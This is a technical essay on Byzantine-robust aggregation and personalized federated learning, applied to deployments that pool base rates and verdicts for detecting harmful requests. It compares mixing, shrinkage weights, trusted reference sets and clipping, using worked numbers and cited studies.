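Suppose six deployments report 0, four report 10, and at most two of the ten are liars. The average of the honest reports is then between 2.5 (if two liars reported 10) and 5 (if two liars reported 0). The median and Krum both return 0, which is too low in every case. Two methods reduce this problem by mixing the reports first.

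Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, works as follows:

1. Shuffle the reports at random.
2. Divide them into buckets of s reports, for example two.
3. Average each bucket.
4. Apply a robust rule to the bucket averages.

In the example, the median of the bucket averages is 5 after about 95% of shuffles and 0 after the rest, when every bucket contains two equal reports. Bucketing divides the variance of honest reports by the bucket size s, but one false report distorts the average of its bucket. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, note that buckets of two can lower a rule's breakdown point from one half to one quarter.

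Nearest-neighbour mixing involves no chance. It comes from Allouah and colleagues in *Fixing by Mixing*:

1. For each report, find the n − f reports closest to it, counting the report itself.
2. Replace the report with the average of that group.
3. Apply a robust rule to the new values.

Here n − f is eight. Each 0 becomes 2.5, the average of six zeros and two tens, and each 10 becomes 5. The median is then 2.5, which is a possible honest average.

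Mixing changes a rule's coefficient from κ to at most 8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1). For the median with five liars among 100, the proven limit on the coefficient falls from 4.5 to 2.3. With ten liars, it rises slightly, from 5.1 to 5.4. Wang and colleagues show that mixing improves the limit only when the share of liars is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is never more than one ninth.

Measured results were better than this limit suggests. In a digit-recognition test from *Fixing by Mixing*, four of the 17 participants were hostile, and the honest participants had very different data. The next table shows each method's lowest accuracy across five attacks. Without attackers, accuracy was 98.0%.

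| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

*PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) reports much worse results from a harder test, in which image classifiers were trained with ten participants, three of them hostile. In the most damaging attack, the hostile participants all send the honest participants' average, shifted by a fraction of the honest standard deviation, so larger differences among honest participants hide a larger shift. Five robust rules with nearest-neighbour mixing reached about 80% accuracy in the best training setup when honest participants had similar data, but only 11% to 25% in the same setup when their data differed strongly, compared with 10% for guessing.

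Their own method, PRODIGY, reached 57% in that setup. It gives a participant more weight if its update is fairly close to the others, but less if the updates nearest to it are suspiciously alike. On handwriting data with 30 hostile participants among 100, it reached 87.5%, while the other rules reached 4% to 22%.

PRODIGY would be risky in a pool whose deployments run the same model, because their honest reports may also be suspiciously alike. It has no proven guarantee, and it did worse against attackers who reversed their gradients. In one setup with differing data, plain averaging reached 64% against that attack and PRODIGY reached 47%. No other defence beat averaging either. Ergisi and colleagues found that an honest update was sometimes closer to a hostile one than to another honest one.

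### When the outlier is the site under attack

Mixing can't make the result reflect a minority's reports if that minority is no larger than f, the assumed number of dishonest deployments. In the first example, where eight of ten deployments reported 0, the median is still 0 after bucketing or nearest-neighbour mixing. Any robust rule has to return 0 here, because n − f of the reports are 0.

Suppose 100 deployments report their base rates for requests to add outsiders. The rate is 1 in 1,000 at 99 deployments and 1 in 20 at the other, which attackers have just discovered. A trimmed mean that allows for ten liars drops the ten highest reports, including the one from the attacked deployment, and returns 1 in 1,000. If the attacked deployment adopts this figure, it will allow requests that its detector flags and lose about ten times as much as if it blocked them.

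The plain average, 0.15%, doesn't help either, because a flagged request would have only a 12% chance of being harmful, still below the 20% threshold. If ten sites are under attack, the honest average is 0.59% and that chance rises to 36%. All 100 sites would then block flagged requests, and the 90 quiet ones would lose about two and a half times as much as they would by allowing everything. Even a perfect estimate of the honest average can therefore be the wrong number for a site to use.

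The pool should also keep the reports that its rule discards. A few high reports from unrelated customers within a day may be the first sign of a new attack, and someone can check the underlying cases before the pool changes its shared verdict.

Another option is to combine reports separately for each type of deployment, such as consultancies and payroll offices. Reports within a group differ less, so robust rules work better, but a small group is easier to capture. Ten liars make up 10% of a pool of 100, but if they all register as payroll offices alongside 15 real ones, they make up 40% of that group.

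Some training methods adjust weights without fixed groups. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) argue that removing suspected participants and weighting the rest equally can leave some categories of data underrepresented. Their method learns the weights together with the model, based partly on the error each participant reports for a trial update. It caps every weight and sets some to zero. In a run with ten participants, four of them hostile, the honest participants soon had stable weights and the hostile ones had almost no weight. A pool could try something similar, but a hostile deployment can lie about its errors.

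### Sharing the features and keeping the decision local

All these methods still produce one answer for everybody. A result from September 2026 drops that requirement and with it the permanent error from honest differences. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, divide a neural network into two parts. The shared layers turn an input into a list of features, such as whether a request came through an untrusted document. A final layer, different for each participant, turns those features into a decision. In each round of training:

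1. Each participant fits its own final layer to a batch of its data, using the current shared layers.
2. It uses a separate batch to calculate how the shared layers should change, and sends only that.
3. The server combines these changes with a robust rule and returns the updated shared layers.

If the same features are sufficient in every deployment, then once the shared layers are right, each honest participant can fit its data by adjusting only its own final layer. Honest updates to the shared layers therefore become more alike as training proceeds, which makes dishonest updates harder to pass off as honest variation. The remaining error shrinks with more rounds and more data.

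Karimireddy and colleagues had found a related solution, using one model large enough to fit everybody's data. But that model can't give the consultancy and the payroll office different verdicts on identical requests unless its input also describes the site.

Toso and colleagues compared their method with robust training of one shared model, using two robust rules and two attacks. With 50 honest and five hostile participants per round, their method's accuracy was 38 to 42 percentage points higher on images and 19 to 22 points higher on handwriting. In a test on exam scores from 139 schools, with 20 honest and five hostile participants per round, its squared error was 3.5% to 17.7% lower.

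The large gain on images probably overstates the protection against liars. Each participant had images from only two of ten classes, so a local final layer had a much easier task than a shared one, with or without an attack. The exam scores are a better guide to what a pool might gain.

The proof depends on several assumptions, and safety judgments meet some of them better than others:

| Assumption | Does it hold for safety judgments? |
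|---|---|
| The same features are sufficient at every site | Plausible if sites differ in base rates or written policies, but not if the answer depends on something that only one site can see, such as a telephone confirmation |
| Honest sites are varied enough to reveal all the features | Doubtful for attacks that only one or two sites have met |
| Training starts close to the right features | Plausible if all sites start from a capable model, although they would also share its blind spots |
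| Few participants are hostile | Depends on how the pool admits members |
| Each site has enough labelled data to fit its final layer | Usually false for harmful cases |

The proof also covers classification only when one class is clearly more likely than the others, but a site that blocks requests once the chance of harm reaches 20% often has to block requests that are probably harmless. The result also limits only the average error, so a detector could satisfy it while missing most attacks at a site where 1 request in 1,000 is harmful.

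The most serious obstacle is the shortage of labelled harmful cases. About three of the consultancy's 3,000 requests are harmful, far too few to fit a final layer with hundreds of weights. An attacker could also distort that layer by sending the site misleading cases, and the proof doesn't cover this because it assumes every honest participant's data is sound.

A much smaller local part avoids most of this difficulty. If two sites differ only in their base rates, the local part can be a single number, the log odds of harm before any evidence. This number is −6.9 for the consultancy and −2.9 for the payroll office. The pool still supplies only likelihood ratios. A site can estimate one number from far fewer cases than a whole layer needs, and it can add further local adjustments as its record grows.

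## Choosing how much weight the local record gets

If the pool supplies only likelihood ratios, each deployment still needs its own base rate. A short local record and the average of other sites can both be badly wrong, so statisticians usually mix the two figures:

estimate = (1 − λ) × local rate + λ × pooled rate

The weight λ is the collaboration level. At 0 the deployment ignores the pool, and at 1 it ignores its own record. Mixing the two suits questions about a kind of request, but reports about one account all concern the same object, so a deployment should still add them up.

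### Borrowing from other sites

Pulling a local figure towards a group average goes by the names shrinkage and partial pooling. If the pool is large and every report is honest, the expected squared error is lowest when

λ = D / (A + D)

- D is the sampling variance of the local rate, or how widely chance alone would scatter it. It equals σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of a single case and m is the number of checked cases.
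- A is the variance of the true rates between sites.

A deployment should therefore borrow more when its own record is short, and when sites differ little.

In the earlier fleet, half the sites are consultancies with a base rate of 0.1% and half are payroll offices with a base rate of 5%. A is 0.0006 and σ² averages 0.024, so λ is about 40/(40 + m), which gives the fleet's average of 2.55% as much weight as 40 of the site's own cases. A flag justifies blocking if the base rate is above the earlier cut-off of 1 in 381, or 0.26%.

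| Local record | λ | Estimated base rate | Flagged request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 checked, none harmful | 0.93 | 2.4% | Block |
| 40 checked, none harmful | 0.50 | 1.3% | Block |
| 400 checked, none harmful | 0.09 | 0.23% | Allow |
| 3,000 checked, 3 harmful | 0.01 | 0.13% | Allow |

Without the pool, the first three sites would all put their base rate at zero and ignore every flag.

A single average is a crude summary of a fleet with two distinct types of site, though. A new site needs about 350 clean checks before its estimate falls below 0.26%. If we knew that every site resembled either the consultancy or the payroll office, about 70 would be enough, because a payroll office has only a 3% chance of 70 clean checks in a row. This is a reason to shrink towards the average of similar deployments when the pool can identify which ones are similar.

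In practice nobody knows A, so the pool has to estimate it from the reports. Charles Stein and Willard James worked out how by 1961. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, use a version that shrinks towards the group's own average:

λ = (k − 3) / V

Here k is the number of groups and V is the sum of squared differences between their estimates and the average, divided by the sampling variance. If the groups' true values are identical, chance alone makes V about k − 1, so λ is close to 1. Real differences increase V and lower λ. With at least four groups and normally distributed errors of equal size, this rule has a lower expected total squared error than the separate estimates, whatever the true values are.

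Efron and Morris tested the rule on 18 baseball players, predicting each one's batting average for the rest of the 1970 season from his first 45 times at bat. The rule gave the group average a weight of 0.79 and reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01. They also estimated how common the infection toxoplasmosis was in 36 cities in El Salvador, where sample sizes differed. The city with the highest measured rate had 29% more cases than its age structure predicted, but its sample was small, and shrinkage cut the excess to 3.5%. The second-ranked city had a much larger sample, so its excess fell only from 21% to 19%, and it moved into first place.

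Hospital statisticians routinely use partial pooling because complication rates at small hospitals are unstable, according to *Hospital Quality Risk Standardization via Approximate Balancing Weights* (2020). When local data are plentiful, partial pooling is only slightly better than fitting separate models. *Bayesian Hierarchical Modelling for Tailoring Metric Thresholds* (2018), which set software-quality thresholds for individual projects, found that partial pooling was nearly twice as effective as one pooled model, but that separate models did almost as well as partial pooling.

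Shrinkage reduces the total error across groups, but it can increase the error for an unusual group. Roberto Clemente, known as an exceptional hitter, batted .400 at first and .346 afterwards, while shrinkage predicted .290 for the later period. Efron and Morris warn that, with k groups, shrinkage can make the expected squared error for a single group as much as k/4 times that of using the group's own record. In a pool of 100 deployments, that is a factor of 25, and the site that attackers have just discovered is the most likely to face an increase that large.

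Their remedy limits how far shrinkage can move any estimate from the local figure. In the baseball data, a limit of 0.68 standard errors changed the prediction for Clemente to .351. It reduced the worst possible expected error for a single player from 4.6 to 1.5 times the error of using his own record, and kept 80% of the rule's guaranteed savings. A safety pool could easily adopt such a limit, because it needs only the site's own estimate and standard error.

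### Allowing for liars

Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, extend this reasoning to pools of n participants, up to f of them Byzantine. Each participant has m cases and wants to know its own true mean. Participant i replaces the plain average with a robust aggregation rule F:

estimate = (1 − λ) × ŷᵢ + λ × F(ŷ₁, …, ŷₙ)

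where ŷᵢ is the average of its own cases. This fits base rates if each checked request counts as 1 when harmful and 0 when harmless.

The estimate can go wrong in three ways. The cases contain sampling noise, the honest average differs from the site's own mean, and the robust rule misses the honest average by an amount that the coefficient κ limits. Allouah and colleagues bound the combined squared error and find the λ that minimises the bound:

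λ* = c·σ²/m / [(κ + 1)·c·σ²/m + ‖μᵢ − μ̄‖² + κΔ²]

- σ²/m is the sampling variance of a local average, called D above. A noisy local record raises λ*.
- c is 1 − 1/(n − f), which is almost 1 in a large pool. It appears because the site's own cases are part of the honest average.
- μᵢ is the site's true mean and μ̄ is the average of the honest sites' true means, so ‖μᵢ − μ̄‖² is the site's squared distance from the honest average.
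- Δ² is the variance of the honest sites' true means.
- κ is the robustness coefficient of the rule F. It multiplies both the sampling noise and Δ², because liars can hide behind either.

For a site at a typical distance from the others, ‖μᵢ − μ̄‖² equals Δ², and the formula simplifies to the ordinary shrinkage weight divided by 1 + κ. Even if all honest sites are identical, λ* can't exceed 1/(1 + κ).

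Their simulations used 600 participants, 100 of them hostile, with σ = 15 and a standard deviation of 2 between honest means. They set κ to f/(n − 2f), which is 0.25. With 20 local cases, σ²/m is 11.25, and

λ* = 11.25 / (1.25 × 11.25 + 4 + 0.25 × 4) = 0.59

The factor c cancels here. With 200 cases, σ²/m is 1.125 and λ* falls to 0.18. A site twice as far from the average as a typical site should use λ* values of 0.36 and 0.06 instead.

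The choice of κ matters as much as the other inputs. The lowest κ any rule can achieve with this many liars is 0.25, while the proven coefficient for a trimmed mean is about 1.9.

| Local cases | No liars | 100 liars, κ = 0.25 | 100 liars, κ = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 2,000 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

A designer who wants protection against the worst possible attack should use the last column. The middle column is reasonable if liars are unlikely to find that attack.

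The formula minimises a loose upper limit on the error. With 20 local cases, a site that ignores the pool has an expected squared error of exactly 11.25. At λ = 0.59 the limit is about 14, so the theorem alone doesn't prove that mixing helps. The simulations are better evidence. Allouah and colleagues varied the number of liars, the noise and the honest differences, and the best λ found by trial followed roughly the same trends as the formula. With 150 liars, a well-chosen λ halved the error compared with local data alone. But the liars in these runs used only one attack, reversing the sign of their reports.

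More data from every participant improves the local estimates, but participants who lie still keep the pooled estimate's error above some minimum. Ye, Sun and Ling found a similar limit in networks that train a model without a central server (*Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity*, 2025).

### Detectors trained with others

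Deployments may also want to train a detector together. In Allouah and colleagues' method, a participant sends its current model to all the others, and each returns the gradient on its own data. The participant combines these gradients with a robust rule, adds the result, weighted by λ, to its own gradient, weighted by 1 − λ, and updates its model. Every participant therefore runs a separate training process, which Allouah and colleagues concede is inefficient.

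For yes-or-no classification, they derive an approximate best weight:

λ* ≈ (√(P/m) − Φ) / ((f/n) × G²), with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1

- P is the complexity of the model (its pseudo-dimension). For a simple linear detector, it is about the number of weights.
- m is the number of labelled local cases.
- Φ is the most by which any model's average error can differ between the site's data and the honest participants' combined data.
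- f/n is the share of liars.
- G² is the limit on disagreement between honest gradients.

If Φ is larger than √(P/m), the best λ is 0 and the site should learn alone. For a detector with 50 weights, this cut-off is 0.5 with 200 local cases and 0.1 with 5,000. A site that differs from the rest by 0.2 should therefore collaborate if it has 200 cases but learn alone if it has 5,000.

These numbers show only the direction, because the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. Including them raises the cut-off for 5,000 cases from 0.1 to about 0.5. The proof also assumes a fixed limit on honest disagreement, and that assumption fails even for the two-point line-fitting example.

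Allouah and colleagues tested the idea with 20 participants on phishing-detection data and handwritten digits. The liars sent reversed gradients, and the robust rule was nearest-neighbour mixing followed by a trimmed mean. With nine liars, full collaboration gave less than 50% accuracy on the participants' own test data, and learning alone did better. With fewer liars, an intermediate λ was often best, as with three liars on the phishing data and with three or six on the digits when local data were scarce. In the phishing tests, when each participant had more data, learning alone overtook full collaboration at a smaller share of liars.

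The honest participants in these tests differed only in their base rates, such as the share of phishing examples, so a detector that keeps the base rate separate might gain more from collaboration than these results suggest. In *Partially Personalized Federated Learning*, Mishchenko, Gorbunov and colleagues (2023) split a model into shared and local parts, like the method with local final layers described earlier. They point out that a suitable split always exists, since a site can make every parameter local, but that ends the collaboration. They leave open how to find a useful split.

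Purely local training is hard to beat even when every participant is honest. *Whom to Trust?* (2025) reports that most methods for giving each participant its own federated model fail to beat it. The paper's own method does, by weighting other participants separately for each example according to their competence on that sort of data. In a pool of shared verdicts, the consultancy might trust payroll offices about forged invoices but ignore them about new channel members.

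### All or nothing

A simpler policy would be to use either the pool or the local record and never mix them. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, prove that one of these two choices is always nearly optimal when everyone is honest, sites have similar amounts of data and the training problem is well behaved. Their argument compares how fast the errors shrink:

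1. Let R² be the average squared distance between the sites' best models and the average of those models. Let m be the number of cases per site and N the total.
2. The error of local training is of the order of 1/m, however much the sites differ.
3. The error of one shared model is of the order of 1/N + R².
4. In the worst case, no method can do better than the order of 1/N plus the smaller of 1/m and R².
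5. If R² is below about 1/m, the shared model therefore matches the limit. If R² is above it, local training does.

This is compatible with the case for intermediate weights, because "of the order of" ignores constant factors. The next table gives the expected squared error for a very large pool without liars, again using the simulation's values (σ = 15 and a standard deviation of 2 between sites).

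| Local cases | Local record only | Pooled average only | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.25 | 4.0 | 2.95 |
| 56 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 1.13 | 4.0 | 0.88 |
| 2,000 | 0.113 | 4.0 | 0.109 |

Mixing helps most when the two options are equally good, in which case it halves the error. It can't do better in this setting because the best mix has an error of AD/(A + D), which is at least half the smaller of A and D. Since the gain is at most a factor of two, a theorem that ignores constant factors doesn't capture it. Chen and colleagues say that the omitted constants are crucial in practice and that more sophisticated methods may do better.

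Liars are a second reason to mix. Allouah and colleagues' formula for classification has the share of liars in the denominator. As that share approaches zero, λ* jumps from 1 to 0 when Φ crosses the cut-off, which is the same all-or-nothing choice. With more liars, λ* changes gradually, because reducing λ a little also reduces the damage they can do.

The theorem is useful to a designer mainly for the procedure that comes with it. A site can train both versions, compare their errors on test cases and keep the better one, without measuring how much sites differ. It can also test a few intermediate values of λ. If the site has very little data or a great deal, a wrong intermediate λ is a bigger risk than not mixing at all, and choosing between the two versions is good enough.

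### Honest sites that exaggerate

Some contributors want the pooled result to suit their own site, though they don't wish to harm the pool. Suppose nine sites have a base rate of 1%, a tenth has 5%, and all ten must use the average of the reported rates. If every site reports truthfully, the average is 1.4%. If the tenth site reports 41%, the average becomes 5%, which is right for that site but five times the others' rate.

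*Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) proves that a participant far from the average can reduce its own expected error by magnifying its report. In one example, four participants with different preferred values jointly choose a single number. The best compromise is 1.25. When the participant that prefers 0 triples its gradient, the result moves to 0.94, and the avoidable loss doubles for the participant that prefers 2. In a large group where everyone is free to exaggerate, everyone ends up with a higher error than under honest reporting.

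One proposed scheme sets a payment for each participant at each training step, proportional to the squared size of its update minus the average squared size of the others' updates. The payments sum to zero, so the server earns nothing. In tests on image and text data with three participants, one of which exaggerated, sufficiently large payments removed the benefit of exaggerating. In a safety pool, this scheme would have a serious flaw, because a site under a new attack honestly has the most unusual data and might have to pay for reporting it.

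A median is a simpler remedy. In the ten-site example it is 1%, whatever the tenth site reports. A site whose true value is above the median can't raise it by reporting an even higher value, and a lower report can only leave the median unchanged or move it further from the site's true value. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, credit Hervé Moulin with proving in 1980 that a site can't do better than report its true value. With an even number of reports, the median is usually taken as the midpoint of the middle two, which again lets sites gain by exaggerating. Adding one fixed, fictitious report prevents this.

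The protection doesn't extend to reports with several parts. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that a participant can sometimes move the geometric median closer to its preferred point by misreporting. This gain has no fixed limit, although large gains require unusual arrangements of the other reports. If a pool collects scores for severity and frequency, taking the median of each separately keeps the protection for a site that cares about only one of them.

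The median of 1% is still wrong for the tenth site. Letting each deployment set its own λ addresses the cause, since a site with a long record can rely on that record and has little reason to distort the pool. *Model-sharing Games* (2020) analyses similar arrangements, in which participants choose how to weight the shared model against their own, or choose a separate weight for every other participant. Sites with short records would still have a motive to exaggerate, but they also have the least evidence about which direction to exaggerate in.

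### Unknown distances, rare harms and unequal errors

The formula for λ* requires the site's true distance from the honest average, which the site can't observe. Using the observed difference instead makes the pool look less relevant than it is. In the simulation's setting with 20 local cases, the observed squared difference averages about 15, of which 11 is sampling noise and 4 is real. A site that used 15 would choose a λ of 0.37 instead of 0.59. Subtracting the noise gives the right squared distance on average, but for one site with 20 cases the result is still mostly chance.

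The pool can estimate the typical distance much better from all its members, as the James–Stein rule does, preferably within one type of deployment. It should calculate the spread from clipped reports. Otherwise a single absurd report would make honest sites seem very different from each other. That would push λ towards 0 everywhere and stop the sharing, even if the report changed no verdict directly. When deployments train a detector together, their gradients also contain information about distance. *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients* (2025) uses them to update each participant's choice of collaborators during training, without assuming fixed groups. Until a site has a usable estimate, Efron and Morris's limit on how far the pool may move it is a sensible safeguard.

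Most sites have no recorded cases of rare, severe harms. Suppose a harm occurs in 1 of 100,000 requests on average, and the standard deviation of the rate across sites is about the same size. The shrinkage weight is then 100,000/(100,000 + m), so a site with 3,000 clean checks should still give the pool a weight of 0.97. The site should take σ² from the pool, because a local record with no harmful cases has no variance. Calculating σ² from that record would make D and λ both 0, which would imply that the harm can't happen there.

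A single best estimate may also be the wrong basis for such decisions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) considers guardrails that block an action if its probability of violating an unknown safety constraint is too high, and keep several interpretations of a safety specification open instead of committing to one. A deployment could be similarly cautious by checking whether its decision would change at the highest base rate that is plausible given both records.

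The formula's other weakness is that it treats errors of the same size alike and leaves out harms that spread beyond the site. In the running example, moving an estimate from 0.1% to 0.2% changes no decision, while moving it from 0.2% to 0.3% means blocking every flagged client. The direction of the error matters too, since a payroll office that wrongly uses the consultancy's base rate loses about 29 times as much as a consultancy that wrongly uses the payroll office's.

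A new site can decide by comparing expected losses. After 20 clean checks, it has a 27% chance of resembling the payroll office. The expected loss per 100,000 requests is then about 1,270 if it blocks flagged requests and about 5,650 if it allows them. It should keep blocking, even though it most likely resembles the consultancy and has no harm in its own record.

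## Testing contributors against a deployment's own checked cases

So far a deployment has used its checked cases only to estimate its own base rate. It can also use them to test contributors by asking each one to judge the same cases. A hostile majority can't outvote this test, because each contributor's score depends only on its own answers.

### A simple test and two ways it fails

Suppose an honest contributor is right 90% of the time, and a liar works out the same answers but reports the opposite, so is right 10% of the time. A disagreement with a checked case is then nine times as likely from a liar as from an honest contributor, and the reverse is true of an agreement. Five disagreements are 9⁵ = 59,049 times as likely from a liar. Seven disagreements and two agreements give the same ratio, because only the difference between the two counts matters.

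The test works even when votes alone are uninformative, as when half the contributors invert theirs. If 90 of 100 contributors invert their votes, five agreements in a row with the deployment's checked cases raise the probability that a contributor is honest from 10% to 99.98%. The test also rarely labels an honest contributor dishonest. The chance that an honest contributor's disagreements ever outnumber its agreements by five is 1 in 59,049.

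A cleverer liar would answer truthfully except on one kind of request, such as requests to add accounts from a domain that the attacker owns. If the checked cases include no such request, this liar scores as well as an honest contributor and gains influence over the one decision it wants to corrupt. If these requests make up 1% of traffic, the consultancy needs about 300 randomly chosen cases for a 95% chance of including at least one.

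The test can also wrongly identify an honest contributor as a liar if its setting differs. The payroll office rightly treats flagged requests as harmful, but 91% of flagged requests at the consultancy are harmless. After five of these harmless requests, the calculation gives odds of 59,049 to 1 that the payroll office is lying. It compares only two explanations and omits a third, that the payroll office is honest but has a different base rate, which predicts the same disagreements. The consultancy can avoid this error by asking for likelihood ratios and applying its own base rate before it compares verdicts. If it can get only verdicts, a low score is a reason for the consultancy to ignore the payroll office, but not for the pool to expel it.

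### What a few checked cases can guarantee

In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) studied crowds in which most raters may be dishonest and collude. If fewer than half the raters are reliable, the crowd's manager has to rate some items personally, because an adversary can create a group that behaves exactly like the reliable one but with the items shuffled.

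The method relies on reliable raters roughly agreeing with one another. Two raters may have no items in common, so the algorithm first fills in the missing ratings by looking for a pattern that many raters share. If reliable raters make up a share α of the crowd, they form one cluster of that size, and at most 1/α separate clusters can be that large. The manager personally rates a few random items and keeps the cluster that best matches those ratings.

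The manager wants the best share β of the items, and accepts a set whose average quality is up to ε worse, on a scale from 0 to 1. Apart from constants and logarithms, this takes

1/(βε²) ratings by the manager and 1/(βα³ε⁴) ratings by each rater

Neither the number of items the vendor must check nor the number each rater must rate grows with the size of the crowd. If the items in a pool were accounts and the goal were to find the most suspicious tenth, the vendor would check about 1,000 accounts with β and ε both at 0.1. To find the worst 1 in 1,000, it would check about 100,000. In the first example, each rater would have to rate 12.5 million accounts if a fifth of the raters were reliable. Steinhardt and his co-authors think that the number for raters can probably be reduced, while the number for the vendor is close to the minimum.

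Reliable raters may be harsher or more lenient than the manager, provided they rank items in roughly the same order. This suits a fleet in which a payroll office and a consultancy agree on which accounts look worse but set different thresholds. However, the proof also requires reliable raters to make independent errors, and copies of one model don't make independent errors.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, consider estimates from data of which only a share α is genuine. Even if α is far below one half, their algorithm can return a list of roughly 1/α answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. For an average, the error of the best answer is at most of the order of

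σ√(log(2/α)/α)

where σ limits the spread of the genuine data. If a fifth of the data is genuine, the list has about five answers and the limit is 3.4σ, times a constant. About log(m) verified data points should be enough to choose among m answers, and in some problems one is enough. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms gave only rough lists, so the answer chosen from the list was rough too.

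The consultancy might receive 0.1%, 5% and 50% as possible base rates. If it has checked 60 random requests and found none harmful, that result is 20 times as likely at 0.1% as at 5%. It needs dozens of checks because a single harmless request is weak evidence about the rate of a rare harm.

The rejected answers may still be honest. Charikar and colleagues show that the same method can separate several genuine groups by treating one as the real data and the others as corrupt. A payroll office could therefore choose 5% from the same list from which the consultancy chose 0.1%. Each site has to choose with its own checked cases, because the guarantee holds only if the verified points come from the same distribution as the data they are meant to identify.

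### Trust scores from a small reference set

FLTrust applies this idea to federated learning. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server collect about 100 clean labelled examples and calculate its own model update from them in every round. It then scores each participant by how closely the participant's update points in the same direction:

scoreᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))

combined update = sum of scoreᵢ × (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) × gᵢ, divided by the sum of the scores

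Here g₀ is the server's update, gᵢ is the update from participant i, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. An update at right angles to the server's, or pointing the opposite way, gets zero weight. The factor ‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖ scales every update to the length of the server's, so a dishonest participant can't gain influence by sending a larger one.

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on handwritten digits with 100 participants, 20 of them hostile. Under an attack designed against it, FLTrust misclassified 6% of digits, compared with 22% for the trimmed mean and 90% for the median. A model trained on the 100 trusted examples alone misclassified 21%, so the participants' updates were worth using even though some were hostile. The trusted examples were useful mainly for judging those updates. When the server also added its own update to the average at full weight, the error under attack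 rose to 94%. Across six datasets, FLTrust withstood hostile shares of roughly 40% to 60% under this kind of attack. Against older attacks on the digits, it withstood a hostile share of 90%.

These results depend on a representative reference set. Cao and colleagues drew a growing share of it from a single digit:

| Share of trusted examples showing one digit | Error without an attack | Error under the attack designed against FLTrust |
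|---|---|---|
| 10% (representative) | 5% | 6% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% |

At 80%, the system looks only slightly worse than normal until somebody attacks it. A designer should therefore test a reference set under simulated attack as well as in ordinary use. FLTrust's formal guarantee holds for any number of hostile participants, but it assumes that the trusted data and every participant's data come from the same distribution.

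### Choosing contributors by their errors

Two methods from 2025 test each submitted model directly on trusted data. Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, calculate each model's loss (its average error on the trusted data), sort the losses into a low and a high group, and average the models in the low group. The argument for such methods is simplest when the server keeps only the model with the lowest loss:

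1. On the trusted data, that model does at least as well as every honest model.
2. Suppose the loss on the trusted data is never more than δ away from the true loss, for any model.
3. The chosen model's true loss is then at most 2δ above the honest average, however many participants lie.

This replaces the assumption that most participants are honest with the assumption that the trusted set is good enough to make δ small. In tests with ten participants, five of whom trained on swapped labels, loss-based clustering reached 98.4% accuracy on handwritten digits. MultiKrum, which picks the reports closest to one another, reached 49.8%, although it was given the number of dishonest participants. The two methods performed equally well on a set of colour photographs. All participants had similar data, and the trusted set contained several thousand labelled examples, far more than most deployments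 could check.

*FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method on participants with different data. The method starts with the model that has the lowest loss on the trusted data and keeps averaging in the next best as long as that loss falls. The table gives its accuracy with ten participants on images of clothing, where guessing would score 10%.

| Attack | FedGreed, mild differences | FedGreed, strong differences | MultiKrum, mild differences | MultiKrum, strong differences |
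|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 swap labels | 87% | 78% | 73% | 60% |
| 8 of 10 swap labels | 83% | 52% | 1% | 11% |
| 3 of 10 add noise | 88% | 19% | 88% | 80% |
| 8 of 10 add noise | 84% | 11% | 10% | 10% |

FedGreed still worked with eight of ten participants hostile when the participants' data differed mildly. When the data differed strongly, three participants who merely added noise made it fail, while MultiKrum still reached 80%. An honest model trained on very unusual data can do as badly on the trusted set as a noisy one, so the losses no longer distinguish them. The attackers in both studies also neither coordinated nor tailored their models to the trusted set.

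A pool could use the same approach for verdicts. The consultancy would compare each contributor's answers with its own checked cases, count a loss of 1 for each false alarm and 4 for each miss, and use only the contributors with low totals.

### Limiting how far others can move an estimate

A deployment with few labelled cases may still have a reasonable estimate of its own, which it can use as an anchor. Self-centred clipping is centred clipping with the deployment's own value as the reference. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, designed it for networks without a central server:

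new value = own value + sum over neighbours of Wⱼ × clip(xⱼ − own value)

Here xⱼ is neighbour j's report and Wⱼ is its weight. The clip function reduces any difference larger than a threshold τ to τ.

Suppose the consultancy's log odds of harm are −6.9. Another consultancy reports −6.5, the payroll office −2.9 and a liar +5, each with a weight of 0.2. Without clipping, the new value is −3.6, a base rate of 2.6%, and the consultancy would block every flagged client. With clipping at τ = 1, the new value is −6.4, or 0.16%, which is still below the cut-off of 0.26%. But if the neighbours repeat their reports and the consultancy starts each round from its latest value, the value passes the cut-off in the third round. The consultancy should therefore start every round from its own record.

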